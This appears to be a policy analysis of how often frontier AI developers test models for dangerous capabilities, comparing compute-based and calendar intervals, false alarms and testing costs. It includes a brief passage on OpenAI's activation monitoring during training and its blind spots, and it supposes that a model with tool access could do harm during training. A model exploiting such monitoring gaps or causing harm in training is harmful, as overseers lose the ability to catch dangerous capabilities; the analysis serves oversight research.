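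Several AI developers have published policies on testing models for dangerous abilities, such as helping to make biological weapons. The early policies set the intervals between tests in effective compute, which counts better training methods as extra computation. A model has four times the effective compute of an older one if it performs as well as the older one would have with four times the training computation.

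In 2023, Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, required tests after every fourfold increase in effective compute, even in the middle of training, and every three months to catch gains from fine-tuning. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP*, a critical commentary, quotes this original rule. In its *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0*, from May 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to test its models after every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of progress in fine-tuning. It planned to set its warning level low enough to allow for progress between rounds of testing.

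Anthropic lengthened its testing interval from three months to six in October 2024. In a review of the first year, Anthropic (2026) reports that its latest tests had finished three days late and that the longer interval would avoid rushed work. The company had also promised to test with a sixfold safety buffer, but its tests in one area weren't designed to establish one, and its methods couldn't predict such a buffer with confidence. Anthropic considered the risk minimal because abilities were then improving fairly smoothly with scale, which would not hold if new abilities appeared suddenly.

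Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2025) kept the fourfold rule but allowed some adjustment. If a model was just below a danger threshold, the official in charge could limit further training to less than a fourfold increase until stronger safeguards were ready. This is a form of adaptive spacing, with shorter gaps where a change matters most. The commentary objected that the company had promised only to check "routinely" whether a full assessment was due, which is weaker than a deadline.

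Current policies instead rely on calendar dates, releases and the developer's judgement. The version of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect in July requires the company to publish a risk report every three to six months. It also requires an extra analysis when Anthropic releases a significantly more capable model, or within 30 days of determining that a model in internal use poses significantly greater risks of certain kinds. These are deadlines for publishing, and Anthropic may test more often. But they don't cover a model still in training unless the company is already using it, and the 30 days begin only once Anthropic has recognised the risk.

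Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) requires a full assessment before a new frontier model's first external release, though it may exempt low-risk releases, such as those to a few trusted testers. For later versions, staff assess various checkpoints after a run of post-training (the fine-tuning and reinforcement learning that follow the main training) to see whether abilities have changed enough to need another full assessment. The company may also test more often if progress is using up its safety buffer. The rules for these assessments no longer include a multiple of compute.

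OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, similarly requires evaluations before deployment and adds that risk assessment "may take place" during development. It treats a single round of testing as a lower bound on what a model can do, which is sensible given how much prompts and fine-tuning can reveal. OpenAI (2026) describes a separate document, the Preparedness Framework, as the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

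Developers of the most advanced models can follow a voluntary European Union code of practice to comply with the EU's AI Act. The code's safety rules, reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, require a full risk assessment at least before a model goes on the market. They also require lighter tests throughout a model's life at trigger points, which the developer may define by time, training compute or stage of development. The developer must justify them to the EU's AI Office, but the code sets no maximum gap between tests, so two companies could both comply while testing at very different intervals.

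### What a fourfold interval could miss

Within a single training run, computation grows in proportion to the number of steps. If a Pythia model were tested each time computation grew fourfold, with the last test at the end of the run, the previous test would fall a quarter of the way through, near step 36,000. The 107 checkpoints saved between those two tests would go untested, and many of the abilities described above would rise from nothing to their full level in that period.

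The GPT-3 addition scores give a rough idea of how much scores change between models. All the GPT-3 models trained on the same amount of text, so their training computation is roughly proportional to their size. On a smooth curve through the three-digit addition scores at 6.7 and 175 billion parameters, the score rises from 0.9% to about 28% with a fourfold increase in size, and to about 42% with a sixfold increase. If a developer tested after every 10% increase in training computation, the score would rise only from 0.9% to about 1.3% before the next test. That would take 15 tests for each fourfold increase, which is realistic for snapshots of one run but not for separately trained models.

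Forecasts can cover part of a long gap between evaluations, but a fourfold gap would have exceeded the range of three of the four forecasts that Snell and colleagues checked against stronger models.

Scheduling evaluations by calendar time instead of compute creates another problem, because a fixed number of months covers more progress when progress speeds up. In Anthropic's example of a doubled rate of progress, effective compute goes from growing ninefold a year to growing 81-fold. Over six months, that raises growth from threefold, which is under the old fourfold limit, to ninefold. Calendar intervals are therefore least adequate when AI is accelerating AI research, which is the situation that worries developers most. Anthropic's extra analyses could shorten the interval, but only if the company notices the change.

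### Tests before and during training runs

Anthropic publishes a system card, a report on a model's tests and safeguards, with each release. Such reports help outsiders judge the finished model, but outsiders can't tell when an ability appeared during training unless the reports list the snapshots tested and the amount of training between them.

OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) describes a recent case of a warning before release. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI determined that Astra, an unreleased model, might have reached the company's Critical threshold for cybersecurity. This and a separate security incident led OpenAI to pause reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and to hold back its largest planned run while it trained and evaluated at smaller scale.

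OpenAI therefore doesn't wait until release to look for dangerous abilities. But the post doesn't give the number of snapshots tested or the gaps between them, so outsiders can't tell whether the warning came soon after Astra gained the ability or long after.

OpenAI also monitors what its models do during training. For models above a certain level of capability, automated detectors inspect the model's internal activity at every token it writes during reinforcement learning with tools, and pass anything suspicious to more thorough automated checks. OpenAI estimates that this adds about 20% to the computation it monitors. Monitoring covers the time between tests, but it can reveal only what a model does. A model that could break into a computer may never try to during training, so monitoring can't replace tests that prompt it to.

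### The case for and against more tests

The argument for shorter gaps between evaluations is strongest for abilities that are dangerous before release. A model that can run code and use tools could do harm during training, and a test just before release would come too late to prevent it. Short automated tests cost little compared with training, as the budget above shows.

Other tests need much more computation. If a test consists of 500 long tasks that use a million tokens each, running it at 100 checkpoints would take at least 5.6% as much computation as a training run on 300 billion tokens. Tests that need expert judgement are even harder to repeat. Anthropic found that its three-month schedule led teams to favour frequent testing over more thorough testing and better methods. A weak test can miss the same ability at every checkpoint, so running it more often may add little.

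Frequent testing also produces more false alarms. A developer who tests 50 abilities at 100 checkpoints runs 5,000 tests. If each test has a 5% chance of wrongly detecting an ability, about 250 will be false alarms. Retesting every alarm with new questions would leave about 12, and a third round would leave fewer than one. The retests would add only about 5% to the number of tests.

This works only if the errors are independent, and a marking program that accepts a wrong answer will probably accept it again in the retest. Requiring three successes also makes real abilities easier to miss. A test that detects an ability 80% of the time would detect it in all three rounds only 51% of the time. For a dangerous ability, the first alarm should therefore be enough to start closer testing and tighten precautions, while a published claim about when the ability began can wait for the retests.

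These costs are a reason to test at two levels. Developers can run cheap automated tests at short, fixed intervals throughout training, and expensive ones after an alarm or before a planned release. Google DeepMind's framework and the EU code already combine light and full assessments this way. If the cheap tests had a maximum interval, set in training steps or effective compute, outsiders could calculate how late a warning could come.
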